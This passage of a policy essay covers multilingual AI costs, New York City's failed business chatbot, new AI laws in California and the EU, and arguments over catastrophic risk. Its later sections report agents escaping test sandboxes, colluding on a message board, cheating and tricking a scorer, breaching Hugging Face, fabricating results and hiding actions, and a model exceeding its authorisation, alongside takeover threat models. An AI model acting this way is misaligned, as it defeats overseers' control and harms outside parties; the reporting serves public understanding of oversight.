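Sarvam's models are the clearest success on language costs. The Indian government chose the company in 2025 to build a national language model and subsidised its computing. Its 30B and 105B models keep the premium between 1.21 and 2.50 for all 25 combinations of language and script that Arimbur and colleagues tested. Sarvam also charges much less per token. The researchers' hypothetical chatbot would cost about 5,000 rupees a month in Marathi with Sarvam's larger model and 103,000 with GPT-4o. They didn't test the quality of the answers, and the lower price may not be worth it if the chatbot gets things wrong.

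Local-language datasets help with both cost and quality, and even a modest amount of data can make a large difference. Serval trained small tokenizers on mixtures of French and English. With no French in the mixture, French needed about 82% more tokens than English, and with a quarter French it needed 17% more. Raising the French share from a quarter to three quarters reduced French tokens by only another 2.3% and increased English tokens by 3.8%. Designing a tokenizer for one language can also make it less efficient for others. A larger tokenizer that Serval designed for French used 30% to 38% more tokens on Spanish and German than the tokenizer from the French company Mistral.

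Repairing an existing model is harder, because the model has learned to work with its old tokens. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, added new tokens for characters that a tokenizer had been splitting into several pieces. In 12 languages, a small Llama model often processed the shortened text much as it had processed the original. This is promising, but it does not show that the model's answers stay as good.

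Open models can help with poor internet connections and high prices. A school can download a small model and run it on its own computer without the internet or paying for each token, and local developers can train it further in their own language. (Whether developers should release the most powerful models this way is a separate dispute about safety.) But a free model may handle the local language inefficiently. Qwen2.5, a popular open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, needs five times as many tokens for Bengali as for English. A school in Bangladesh would therefore wait longer for responses, and its computer is probably slow already.

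Governments discussed access at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the fourth in a series that began in Britain in 2023. One result was the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, which recognise that testing in many languages needs strengthening, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. Better tests would show developers where their models fail, but would not ensure that developers fix the failures.

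The previous summit, in Paris in February 2025, launched Current AI, a foundation that supports AI in the public interest, including open data and tools. Governments, charities and companies pledged an initial $400 million. Neither the pledges nor a count of funded projects or published datasets would show how many people have gained a system they can use. Daepp and Slaughter suggest a better measure, which is whether use in a language rises after a company releases a model that handles that language well.

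### Whether wider access spreads harm

A chatbot that gives bad advice will mislead more people if another hundred million start using it. The new users may also be less able to notice the mistakes. For example, a villager who lives a day's travel from a clinic may act on a chatbot's answer about a fever because there is no doctor nearby to check it.

Safety work has the same bias towards English. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers rarely do safety training in other languages, and that when they do, they cover only a few widely used ones. Most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. A model that reliably refuses to encourage self-harm in English may fail to refuse in Amharic, and the company might never find out. Daepp and Slaughter warn that closing the gap in access to AI could create a new gap in who is harmed by it.

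Speakers of unsupported languages still use AI systems, however. Copilot's users in Asia and Africa turned to English, and people are less likely to spot a mistake in a language they read with difficulty. Better support for their own languages could therefore make existing use safer and bring in new users.

The objection is strongest where a mistake does serious damage and the user can't detect it. Even if a chatbot answers medical questions well in English, a health ministry should have Amharic speakers and local doctors test it in Amharic before promoting it for use in that language. The ministry should also compare the chatbot's answers with the help people get now, which may be none. For a student who wants a physics lesson explained again, a chatbot that is sometimes wrong may still be much better than nothing, especially if a teacher can correct any mistakes the next day.

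## What companies and governments are asked to do

People who want today's AI systems fixed ask for testing before release, independent audits, public reports of failures, liability for mistakes, human review of important decisions, stricter rules for government purchasing, and training for users. New York City's chatbot for business owners is a good case for judging these measures because journalists and auditors documented how it failed.

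### The New York chatbot

The city launched the chatbot in autumn 2023, under Mayor Eric Adams. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and officials promised business owners trusted information from more than 2,000 official web pages.

Reporters at The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, then asked the city's chatbot questions a business owner might ask. *NYC’s AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) reports that it said businesses could conceal funeral prices, which federal rules forbid, and that it made similar errors in other languages. Ten staff members separately asked whether landlords had to accept housing vouchers, which help poorer tenants pay their rent. The chatbot told all ten that they didn't, although city law requires it, with rare exceptions. On another occasion, it gave a Markup reporter the right answer. In Princeton CITP's account, by contrast, the ten got different answers.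 Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City’s AI chatbot*, reports that it also suggested an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, and that a restaurant could serve cheese a rat had bitten.

Adams kept the chatbot online, arguing that new technology improves when users find its faults. The city put a stronger warning on the page, telling visitors not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. Reporters for The Markup asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, and it said they could (*Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*, 2024). The city later improved some answers and apparently limited the questions the chatbot would answer.

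Its answers were still unreliable in 2025. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), it gave no useful answer to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but gave a detailed one when auditors changed the last words to "5 year old kid". The auditors worried about the effect on people with learning disabilities or limited English, and Zhou and colleagues found the same problem in their experiment.

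In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and proposed closing it to save money. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city had taken it down by 4 February. Building its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000.

### Before release

The city could have found the worst errors with little work. Its lawyers could have written 100 common questions with correct answers, phrased each question in five ways, and asked the chatbot each version five times. Checking the 2,500 replies at two minutes each would have taken about 83 hours, or two weeks of one lawyer's time. The lawyer would be essential because checking only whether the replies agreed would miss any wrong answer the chatbot gave every time.

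Such a test has to resemble real use, unlike the sepsis tool's, and include questions from people who write poor English. New York's technology office tested its chatbot in 2023 but gave the auditors only a one-page summary, too vague to show whether anyone had looked for wrong or inconsistent answers.

Adams had a point, since real users ask things that no tester thinks of. But a city can discover those questions with a few dozen volunteers who know they are taking part in an experiment and can call an official. It can also choose a less ambitious design. Los Angeles told Offenhartz that it carefully selected the content for its chatbots and didn't use language models. Such a chatbot answers fewer questions, but officials know in advance what answers it can give.

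A government that buys AI from a supplier has the most influence before it pays. It can write the test into the contract, withhold money until the system passes, and require access for auditors. These conditions slow purchasing and may put off small suppliers. New York's experience suggests that written requirements do little unless someone enforces them. The chatbot was part of MyCity, an online portal on which the city spent more than $100 million through over 120 agreements. The New York City Comptroller found that the technology office had paid one contractor $2.5 million under contracts that required project plans and cost estimates, but the office could produce no evidence that it had received them. The office said it had held its suppliers accountable.

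### After release

Independent auditors are useful partly because the people who run a system have reasons to judge it favorably. New York's technology office put the chatbot's accuracy above 95%. The auditors replied that the office had divided by fewer questions than users had asked. With all the questions included, accuracy in August 2025 was between 84.8% and 92.7%.

The two sides also disagreed about complaints. In July and August 2025 people asked more than 2,200 questions, but only 70 users rated the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported that 71% of those who gave feedback were dissatisfied. The office preferred a figure of about 2.25%, roughly the same 50 complaints divided by all the questions. Neither figure is a good estimate of how many users were poorly served, because annoyed people may be more likely to rate an answer, and users who gave no rating may have believed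 a wrong one.

The auditors made seven recommendations, including structured attempts to make the chatbot fail, and the office disagreed with all of them. The chatbot finally closed because of a budget gap, after a member of Mamdani's transition team who had seen the press reports suggested it as a possible saving. The city had needed a rule, agreed before the launch, about how many wrong answers would take the chatbot offline, and someone outside the technology office with the power to apply it. Detecting the errors was a smaller problem, since they had been public for 22 months by the time the chatbot closed.

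A public record of failures might at least warn other cities. The AI Incident Database's *New York City landlords and tenants* lists the case under 29 March 2024, the day The Markup published its story. Such a list is cheap to maintain, but it depends on someone else noticing the failure. Compulsory reporting could reveal failures that journalists miss, and Narayanan and Kapoor favour it as a policy that would help however AI develops. California already requires developers of the most advanced models to report safety incidents. A similar rule for ordinary products would need a sensible threshold. Reports of every wrong answer would overwhelm a regulator, but companies that set their own threshold may report very little.

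### Who pays for a wrong answer

Liability gives whoever runs a chatbot a financial reason to check it, and courts can impose it without a new agency. The usual example is the order that made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's false promise of a discount. At a panel in March 2024, New York City's commissioner for small business services mentioned that case and said "That can't happen to government", according to a recording that The Markup describes. He also said the city's chatbot had earned people's trust. Later that month, The Markup published its findings about the chatbot.

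Liability works best for customers with a clear loss and enough money at stake to make a claim worthwhile. The Air Canada customer knew what he had lost and who had misled him. A waiter whose employer takes his tips on the advice of New York's chatbot may never learn that a chatbot was involved, and his obvious claim is against the employer. The Markup found it hard to tell whether anyone had acted on the chatbot's false answers. Fear of lawsuits can also lead companies to strengthen their disclaimers without fixing the answers, much as New York first did, and it might lead small businesses to drop chatbots that were mostly useful.

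### Human review and California's new law

Wang and colleagues call for a right to an explanation and an appeal, and employees in California will soon have part of that right. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, the act bars employers in the state from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone.

According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, an employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate the result. The reviewer can use the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files and witness interviews. If software rates a warehouse worker as slow, for example, a reviewer might find that her scanner was broken that week. The employer can't use a result that the reviewer fails to corroborate or finds misleading. It must also notify the worker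 in writing and, if she asks, describe the data the system used.

The law could affect many workplaces. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* cites an OECD survey in which 90% of American managers said they had at least one automated management tool. State officials and local prosecutors will enforce the law, and employers will pay for the reviewers' time.

Human review can easily become a formality if reviewers adopt a model's biases, as they did in the experiment that Roy and colleagues cite. Corroborating evidence is a better safeguard than a signature, but there will be no results to examine before July 2027. The law also leaves "primarily relies" undefined, so an employer could claim that a score was only one of several factors.

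The law does not cover hiring. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill of the same name in 2025. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, that bill would have covered hiring and promotion, protected contractors, and usually required employers to give notice before using a system. Newsom objected to its "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools", HR Dive reports. Business groups had complained that the bill would make contractors more expensive for small firms, according to Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*. The narrower law is easier for employers to follow but does not help applicants rejected by CV-screening software.

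Californian legislators also passed more specific measures. From January 2027, employers may not use AI surveillance tools to infer workers' emotions, unless the tools ensure safety. The AI Now Institute wanted something similar in 2019. Employers must also state in mass layoff notices when automation is wholly or substantially the cause. Another law, described in PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement.

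### Training users

The European Union's AI Act originally required companies that supply or use AI systems to ensure that their staff understood them. An amendment adopted in July 2026 requires companies only to take measures to support that understanding. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the change by citing the burden on small firms and the difficulty of applying one strict duty to everyone. California, by contrast, has introduced a requirement that educational institutions train staff and students about AI.

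Training users would probably not have solved the problem with New York's chatbot. The city told users to check its answers against the links it provided, but The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026), a reprint of the original investigation, notes that the chatbot often provided none. A shopkeeper who asked about the law because they didn't know it would have had trouble spotting a wrong answer. Training is more promising for people who can judge the output, such as a programmer reviewing code or a recruiter who knows what a job involves.

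### Which problems to fix first

Governments and companies can't do all this for every system at once. They could rank problems by how severe they are, how many people they affect and how easy they are to fix, but these criteria often conflict. An employer can give every applicant a fairer chance by shuffling a list of CVs with a few lines of code, while helping families wrongly accused of fraud because of a computer program takes staff, money and years of appeals.

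Multiplying severity by the number of people affected is not enough to compare harms. If a bad chatbot wastes ten minutes for each of 10,000 customers, they lose about 69 days in total. If police jail a man for 69 days because face-recognition software misidentified him, he loses the same amount of time, but hardly anyone would call the two harms equally bad.

Supporters of the present-first view also disagree about whose losses to count. Bender and Hanna emphasise people who have AI used on them and can't switch to a better product. Narayanan and Kapoor also count people whom a rule deprives of a useful system. For some predictive programs, Wang and colleagues would first question whether anyone should use them, then ask how to repair them. The most defensible order is probably to start with severe harms that people can't avoid and make easy repairs at the same time, since a company can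 shuffle its CVs without taking staff away from an appeals office.

### Europe's categories and its delay

The AI Act ranks systems largely by field of use. Apart from bans, its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that such broad categories can block useful applications, because risk may vary more within a field than between fields. An insurer might use one program to decide whether to pay claims and another only to turn scanned forms into text. They also object to rules that treat automation as all or nothing, because these give companies little reason to try new forms of supervision that don't involve a person in every decision.

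The July amendment narrows the category of safety components by excluding AI features in machines that only add convenience or efficiency. Its biggest change is to the timetable. According to National Law Review, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems will start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The duties for AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery will start on 2 August 2028.

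The EU defends the delay by admitting that its own preparations were late. Companies would have had to comply before the technical standards explaining how were ready, and national arrangements for checking compliance were also behind schedule. Firms that guessed at the requirements might have had to do the work twice, and small firms might have withdrawn useful products. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the European Parliament backed a delay by 569 votes to 45, with fixed dates so that companies could plan.

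The main argument against the delay is that it harms the people the Act is meant to protect. Someone denied a loan by a faulty program in early 2027 won't be protected by these duties, even though the EU insists that it is not reducing the level of protection. Companies that prepared on time have spent money that their slower rivals haven't, and industry may find it easier to ask for a second postponement. The delay also gives countries until August 2027, VdA notes, to set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test a system under a regulator's supervision.

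The lack of standards is a good reason to postpone duties that depend on them, but a weaker reason to postpone the rest. For example, an employer doesn't need a technical standard to tell applicants that software is screening them.

Other parts of the Act are already in force. National authorities gained their enforcement powers in August 2026, although countries must first set those authorities up, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Since 2 December 2026, providers have had to mark AI-generated content. The amendment also bans AI systems intended to produce sexual images of people without their consent, and systems without adequate safeguards that foreseeably produce such images.

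Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also lists wider permission to use sensitive personal data to detect bias, which could help with fairness. A bank can't tell whether its software makes more mistakes about one ethnic group if it doesn't know who belongs to that group. The permission applies only where using such data is strictly necessary, because a bank could also leak or misuse the data.

### Rules and spending that help people use AI

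Narayanan and Kapoor think governments can both regulate AI and promote its adoption. A US law passed in 2000 made electronic signatures valid, which gave people more confidence to do business online. After the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules for small drones in 2016, the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose rapidly, though some of that growth might have come from drones getting cheaper.

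They also want governments to pay for things that companies tend to underfund because everyone can benefit from them, such as AI literacy, digitised records and open government data. People already ask chatbots about tax and welfare rules, and if governments don't offer their own, people will rely on private products that are less accountable. Narayanan and Kapoor cite New York's chatbot as an example of a government moving too fast, but they think a government can also lose public trust if too much caution leaves its services poor.

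More open data alone would not have fixed that chatbot, which could already draw on 2,000 official pages. Some useful improvements to public services don't need AI. The MyCity project also let parents apply online for help with childcare, and 46% of the 140,760 applications came from people who weren't eligible. The New York City Comptroller suggested that the form check the child's age and the household's income, and warn parents who seemed not to qualify. The technology office objected that state law leaves eligibility decisions to social service agencies. The auditors replied that a warning isn't a decision, and that parents could still apply after seeing it.

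## The case for putting catastrophic risk first

People who put catastrophic risk first think extinction is unlike harms that can be corrected, because nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. When the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI by 16 months, for example, it accepted that faulty programs might refuse some people loans in the meantime. Those people can complain or apply elsewhere, and legislators can change the timetable again if the delay goes badly.

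### Acting before there is proof

Their argument has five steps:

1. Nobody can correct an extinction afterwards.
2. It would kill everyone, including people who never used AI.
3. Defences take years to prepare.
4. AI is becoming more capable quickly.
5. Serious work therefore has to begin before anyone can prove that the danger is real.

Defences against dangerous AI take time to prepare, so work on them has to start at least that long before the danger arrives. If preparation takes eight years and the danger arrives in 2040, people can wait until 2032. If it arrives in 2031, they should have started in 2023. Nobody knows when it will arrive, and the clearest evidence may come only shortly before it does. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) compares waiting for that evidence to "purchasing a fire extinguisher when your house is already aflame".

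Sceptics answer that people can't usefully prepare for a machine they don't yet understand. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the computer scientist Michael Littman, who compared such preparation to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. They reply that AI systems already exist, so researchers have something to work on.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, partly agrees with Littman. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much. He compares trying to solve alignment with them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models are capable enough, and misbehave in enough ways, that researchers could use extra time well. So even people who fear a catastrophe disagree about when preparation becomes useful.

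### How much depends on future generations

Most of the argument holds even for someone who cares only about people already alive. Extinction would kill about eight billion of them, and Coxon and Hubinger were warning about the next decade. How fast AI is improving and how long defences take to develop are factual questions, and the answers don't depend on how much future generations matter.

Concern for future generations matters most to the claim that extinction is uniquely bad. If only the living count, a disaster that kills everyone is about 1% worse than one that kills 99% of people. It could be many times worse if everyone who might be born later counts too, because the surviving 1% might rebuild. A gradual but permanent loss of human control would also mainly harm people who haven't been born.

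The case for putting catastrophic risk first needs different amounts of evidence depending on whether it counts only living people or future people too. Breakthrough Journal describes a 2025 study in which RAND, an American research organisation, ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there aren't enough usable warheads. Such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions, and the magazine concludes that extinction is the wrong standard for judging AI safety. Someone who counts only living people can accept this conclusion and still put catastrophic risk first, but it is a bigger problem for a case that rests on the loss of all future people.

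### The evidence from 2026

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei points out that AI models could once hardly produce a single coherent line of code, and that within four years they were writing most of the code at major AI companies. Another sign of rapid progress, Alberto suggests in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, is OpenAI's claim in September to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

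AI is also doing more of the research that produces the next AI. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Amodei says progress has been drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI is helping to develop AI. He fears that progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

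Faster progress would worry people less if agents reliably did only what they were told. In May METR published a study of agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some escaped their test environments, and others made up results or tried to hide what they had done.

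### What happened at Hugging Face

The best-known incident came two months later, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit security flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got around both restrictions, exchanged information on an improvised message board, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. Nobody had told them to attack the company; they were looking for a way to pass the test.

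OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at the company for a total of six days. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, which has the same title, about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting their answers. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents exchanged about 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

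Some of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, but those made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. The agents kept trying when they should have stopped. Many agents already had the expected answer but had read that the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

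Some agents wrote that the activity was unethical and took no part. Another wrote that it should not harm outside systems, but went ahead after a different agent posted a message telling it to.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board and some forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't grasp how much the agents were communicating. Their repairs happened to erase the board, but the agents had rebuilt it by 8 July. OpenAI didn't link its own models to the attack until 20 July.

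Outsiders still don't have a full account. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI dictated the terms of the investigation and limited it to one week, though the events had lasted two months. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) notes that the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to search the records. They found no case of it lying but weren't confident they would have noticed one.

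### Loss of control or poor security

Amodei thinks the incident is easy to dismiss because it did little damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", which is a personal impression rather than a probability. She was unsure whether there would be another warning before it was too late.

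Other people think OpenAI was careless with dangerous software. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses the alarms that OpenAI missed, and *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, points to gaps in monitoring and governance. Breakthrough Journal's writers say the agents were given impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing power and a poorly secured test environment, and used tactics they had learned in training. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was working out what it could do.

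Much of this is compatible with Amodei's fear. Poor security explains how the agents got out and why nobody stopped them sooner, but it doesn't explain why hundreds of them joined an attack that nobody had ordered. OpenAI says that training had sometimes rewarded cheating, which made the agents more likely to cheat later. Breakthrough Journal gives much the same explanation and finds it unmysterious. But an agent that has only learned that breaking rules works can still do serious damage, even without malice or a will of its own. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company called the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security.

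The most reassuring evidence comes from tests OpenAI ran afterwards, which found that giving a model the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT could cut its tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. If those figures are right, ordinary safeguards would probably have prevented most of the harm. But OpenAI had a reason to look for reassuring results and already knew what its monitors needed to catch. A hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring when a company runs thousands of agents and one can pass its discoveries to the rest.

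A later model makes the incident harder to treat as a single lapse. In September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI had said in August that it was speeding up its work on this kind of fault, so the problem was evidently not easy to fix. On the other hand, testing caught the fault before the model reached the public, as product testing should. But the decision to stop the release was OpenAI's own, and people who put catastrophe first don't want to depend on the company making that choice.

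### The calls to slow down

Amodei's September essay borrows a phrase from *Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter from employees of AI companies. He wants outside evaluators to work inside each leading company with access similar to an employee's. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and he wants the governments of those countries to seek agreement with authoritarian governments. He believes even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to improve alignment.

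The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI expressed support for the proposal. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's development.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced work. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, the speed limit could mean waiting 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei still opposes a complete stop, which he calls neither feasible nor desirable,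 partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Many people with similar fears find this too weak. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence outright. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate" and argues that a company racing to stay ahead encourages others to race too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the AI Futures Project, told The Indian Express that a corner shop needs more safety paperwork to sell a hot sandwich than OpenAI needs to run thousands of agents.

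People who don't share the fears also raise objections. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes harm more likely, but he doesn't want the industry to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a good reason to let someone else write the rules, but it isn't evidence that the danger is small. A law with independent enforcement would meet much of Karpf's concern.

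These proposals offer little to the people the present-first view focuses on. The employees asked for ways to slow the most advanced work, which wouldn't help someone whose CV a faulty program has already rejected. Amodei's opening list of risks contains loss of control, the use of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Economic disruption could affect people very soon, and criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, but the list leaves out wrongful arrests, biased hiring and false answers. Mowshowitz writes that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, "leaving the economic and social impacts". Many supporters of the present-first view would say those impacts are the main problem.

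### Replies to the normal technology view

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow institutions to delay AI's effects, which gives people time to adapt. Amodei draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same slowness. In his essay on policy, he compares governments to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. If legislators take years to agree on a safety law, preparation has to begin sooner. Slowness can have both effects at once. A hospital's caution may protect its patients from a bad product while a parliament's delay leaves everyone exposed to an attack that doesn't involve the hospital.

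Some critics also reject the comparison with electricity, because earlier inventions gave people better tools while AI may replace the thinking that directs the tools. They cite chess, where Garry Kasparov argued for years after losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997 that a person working with a computer would beat the strongest computer playing alone. This seemed right for a while, but as programs improved, the human partner stopped adding anything. Narayanan and Kapoor hope that people working with AI will keep their advantage over AI acting alone, but that hope might fail in the same way.

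Chess is an unusually favourable example for this argument because its rules never change and everyone agrees on who has won. Running a company or a government involves disputed goals and requires other people's consent. Kapoor and colleagues also found AI much weaker at open-ended research than at tasks with answers that are easy to check. Chess does show that the value of human help can disappear, but not when this might happen elsewhere or in which occupations.

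Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with their critics about business incentives. They think poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using. The critics answer that companies in a race may accept the errors to avoid falling behind. The Hugging Face incident gives some support to both sides. OpenAI ran powerful agents without the safeguards it uses for customers, which suggests it was in a hurry. It then paused part of its training and moved staff to safety work, at what it called significant cost, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor. But that cost came only after the attack, and a catastrophe might leave no chance to learn from it.

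### How fast, and how soon

The fear of a sudden escape from human control depends heavily on AI speeding up its own development, and evidence of that is still limited. In its November study, METR attributed 80% of the rough doubling in Anthropic's pace to AI's help with code. If the pace went from 1 to 2, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8, slightly short of a doubling. This is the best-documented case, and it covers only one company and one kind of task. Nobody has yet shown that AI alone has caused a sustained doubling of research speed across the field. Amodei may know of better evidence inside Anthropic, but outsiders can't check it.

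Forecasts of advanced AI differ by decades. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus listed an expected date of August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general system. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median year of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction. Both medians assume that such AI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely.

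Part of the gap comes from differing definitions. The institute's panel had a demanding standard in mind, a system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute also warns that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. None of these dates is a forecast of extinction, since a very capable system might be well controlled and a less capable one might still help someone make a weapon.

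If dangerous AI is a long way off, that weakens the case for urgency only if preparation is short. If good defences take five years to develop and dangerous AI arrives in 2050, the work could wait until 2045, and there would be a strong case for putting today's users first. If the defences take 25 years, the work should have started in 2025. Amodei hopes that a year or two more would make a large difference, while Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy warn that safety might take longer to develop than superintelligence itself. The people most worried about catastrophe therefore disagree about how long preparation will take as well as when dangerous AI will arrive, and there are far fewer forecasts of the former.

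## The case for pursuing both together

People who favor pursuing both think much of the work on today's systems is worth doing whether dangerous AI is five years away or 25, which might appeal to someone unsure of the timing. They argue that present harms could build up to a catastrophe, that the two camps agree more than their quarrels suggest, and that "AI safety" should cover every harm AI does. Many also assume that fixing today's systems will make later ones safer, a factual claim that is the hardest part of the case to check.

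### How small harms could add up

Most writing about AI and extinction imagines a sudden event. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, thinks a true existential catastrophe must be a single decisive moment. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this kind of risk decisive. The usual example is an imagined superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, so it seizes the world's resources for its factories and kills the people who might switch it off.

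Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, contrasts this with accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions caused by AI gradually weaken a society until some shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. No single system has to be superintelligent. She compares the process to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

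Her reasoning comes from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A disturbance in one part spreads to others, which may amplify it, as when one trading error sets off a chain of automated trades. A healthy society absorbs most shocks, but any damage it fails to repair leaves it less able to absorb the next one. Beyond some threshold, a modest shock can cause collapse.

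Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Fake content has made public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals use insecure household devices to attack larger networks. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Already unstable markets crash. People no longer trust what they are told, so governments struggle to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

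One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast harm can travel, but it is a poor example of permanent harm because most of those economies recovered. The scenario also relies on an attack that would be a historic disaster by itself, so the collapse would not result from small harms alone. Kasirzadeh accepts that researchers still need to test the idea, for instance with simulations.

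Even if she is right, many improvements to today's AI have little to do with existential risk. She says herself that only some social harms have existential implications. Mass surveillance and insecure power grids are plausible examples. It is hard to see how the price of a chatbot in Marathi could contribute to existential risk, so anyone who wants to lower that price needs a different argument.

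### How today's AI could worsen older dangers

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) looks at dangers that AI didn't create, such as pandemics and nuclear war. It uses Ord's idea of a risk factor, which is something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or weakens people's ability to respond, without being one itself. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might push them to develop or use worse weapons.

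They think AI already affects several such factors. Social media companies use it to choose posts that hold people's attention, which can favour angry or false ones. A polarised parliament then finds it harder to pass laws that prepare for disasters, and a distrustful public is less likely to accept quarantine or vaccines. Countries that fear losing a race to develop AI may cooperate less and neglect safety. If those countries have nuclear weapons, the tension could make a first strike more likely. AI surveillance could also help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely, which would be an existential catastrophe if its rule covered the whole world.

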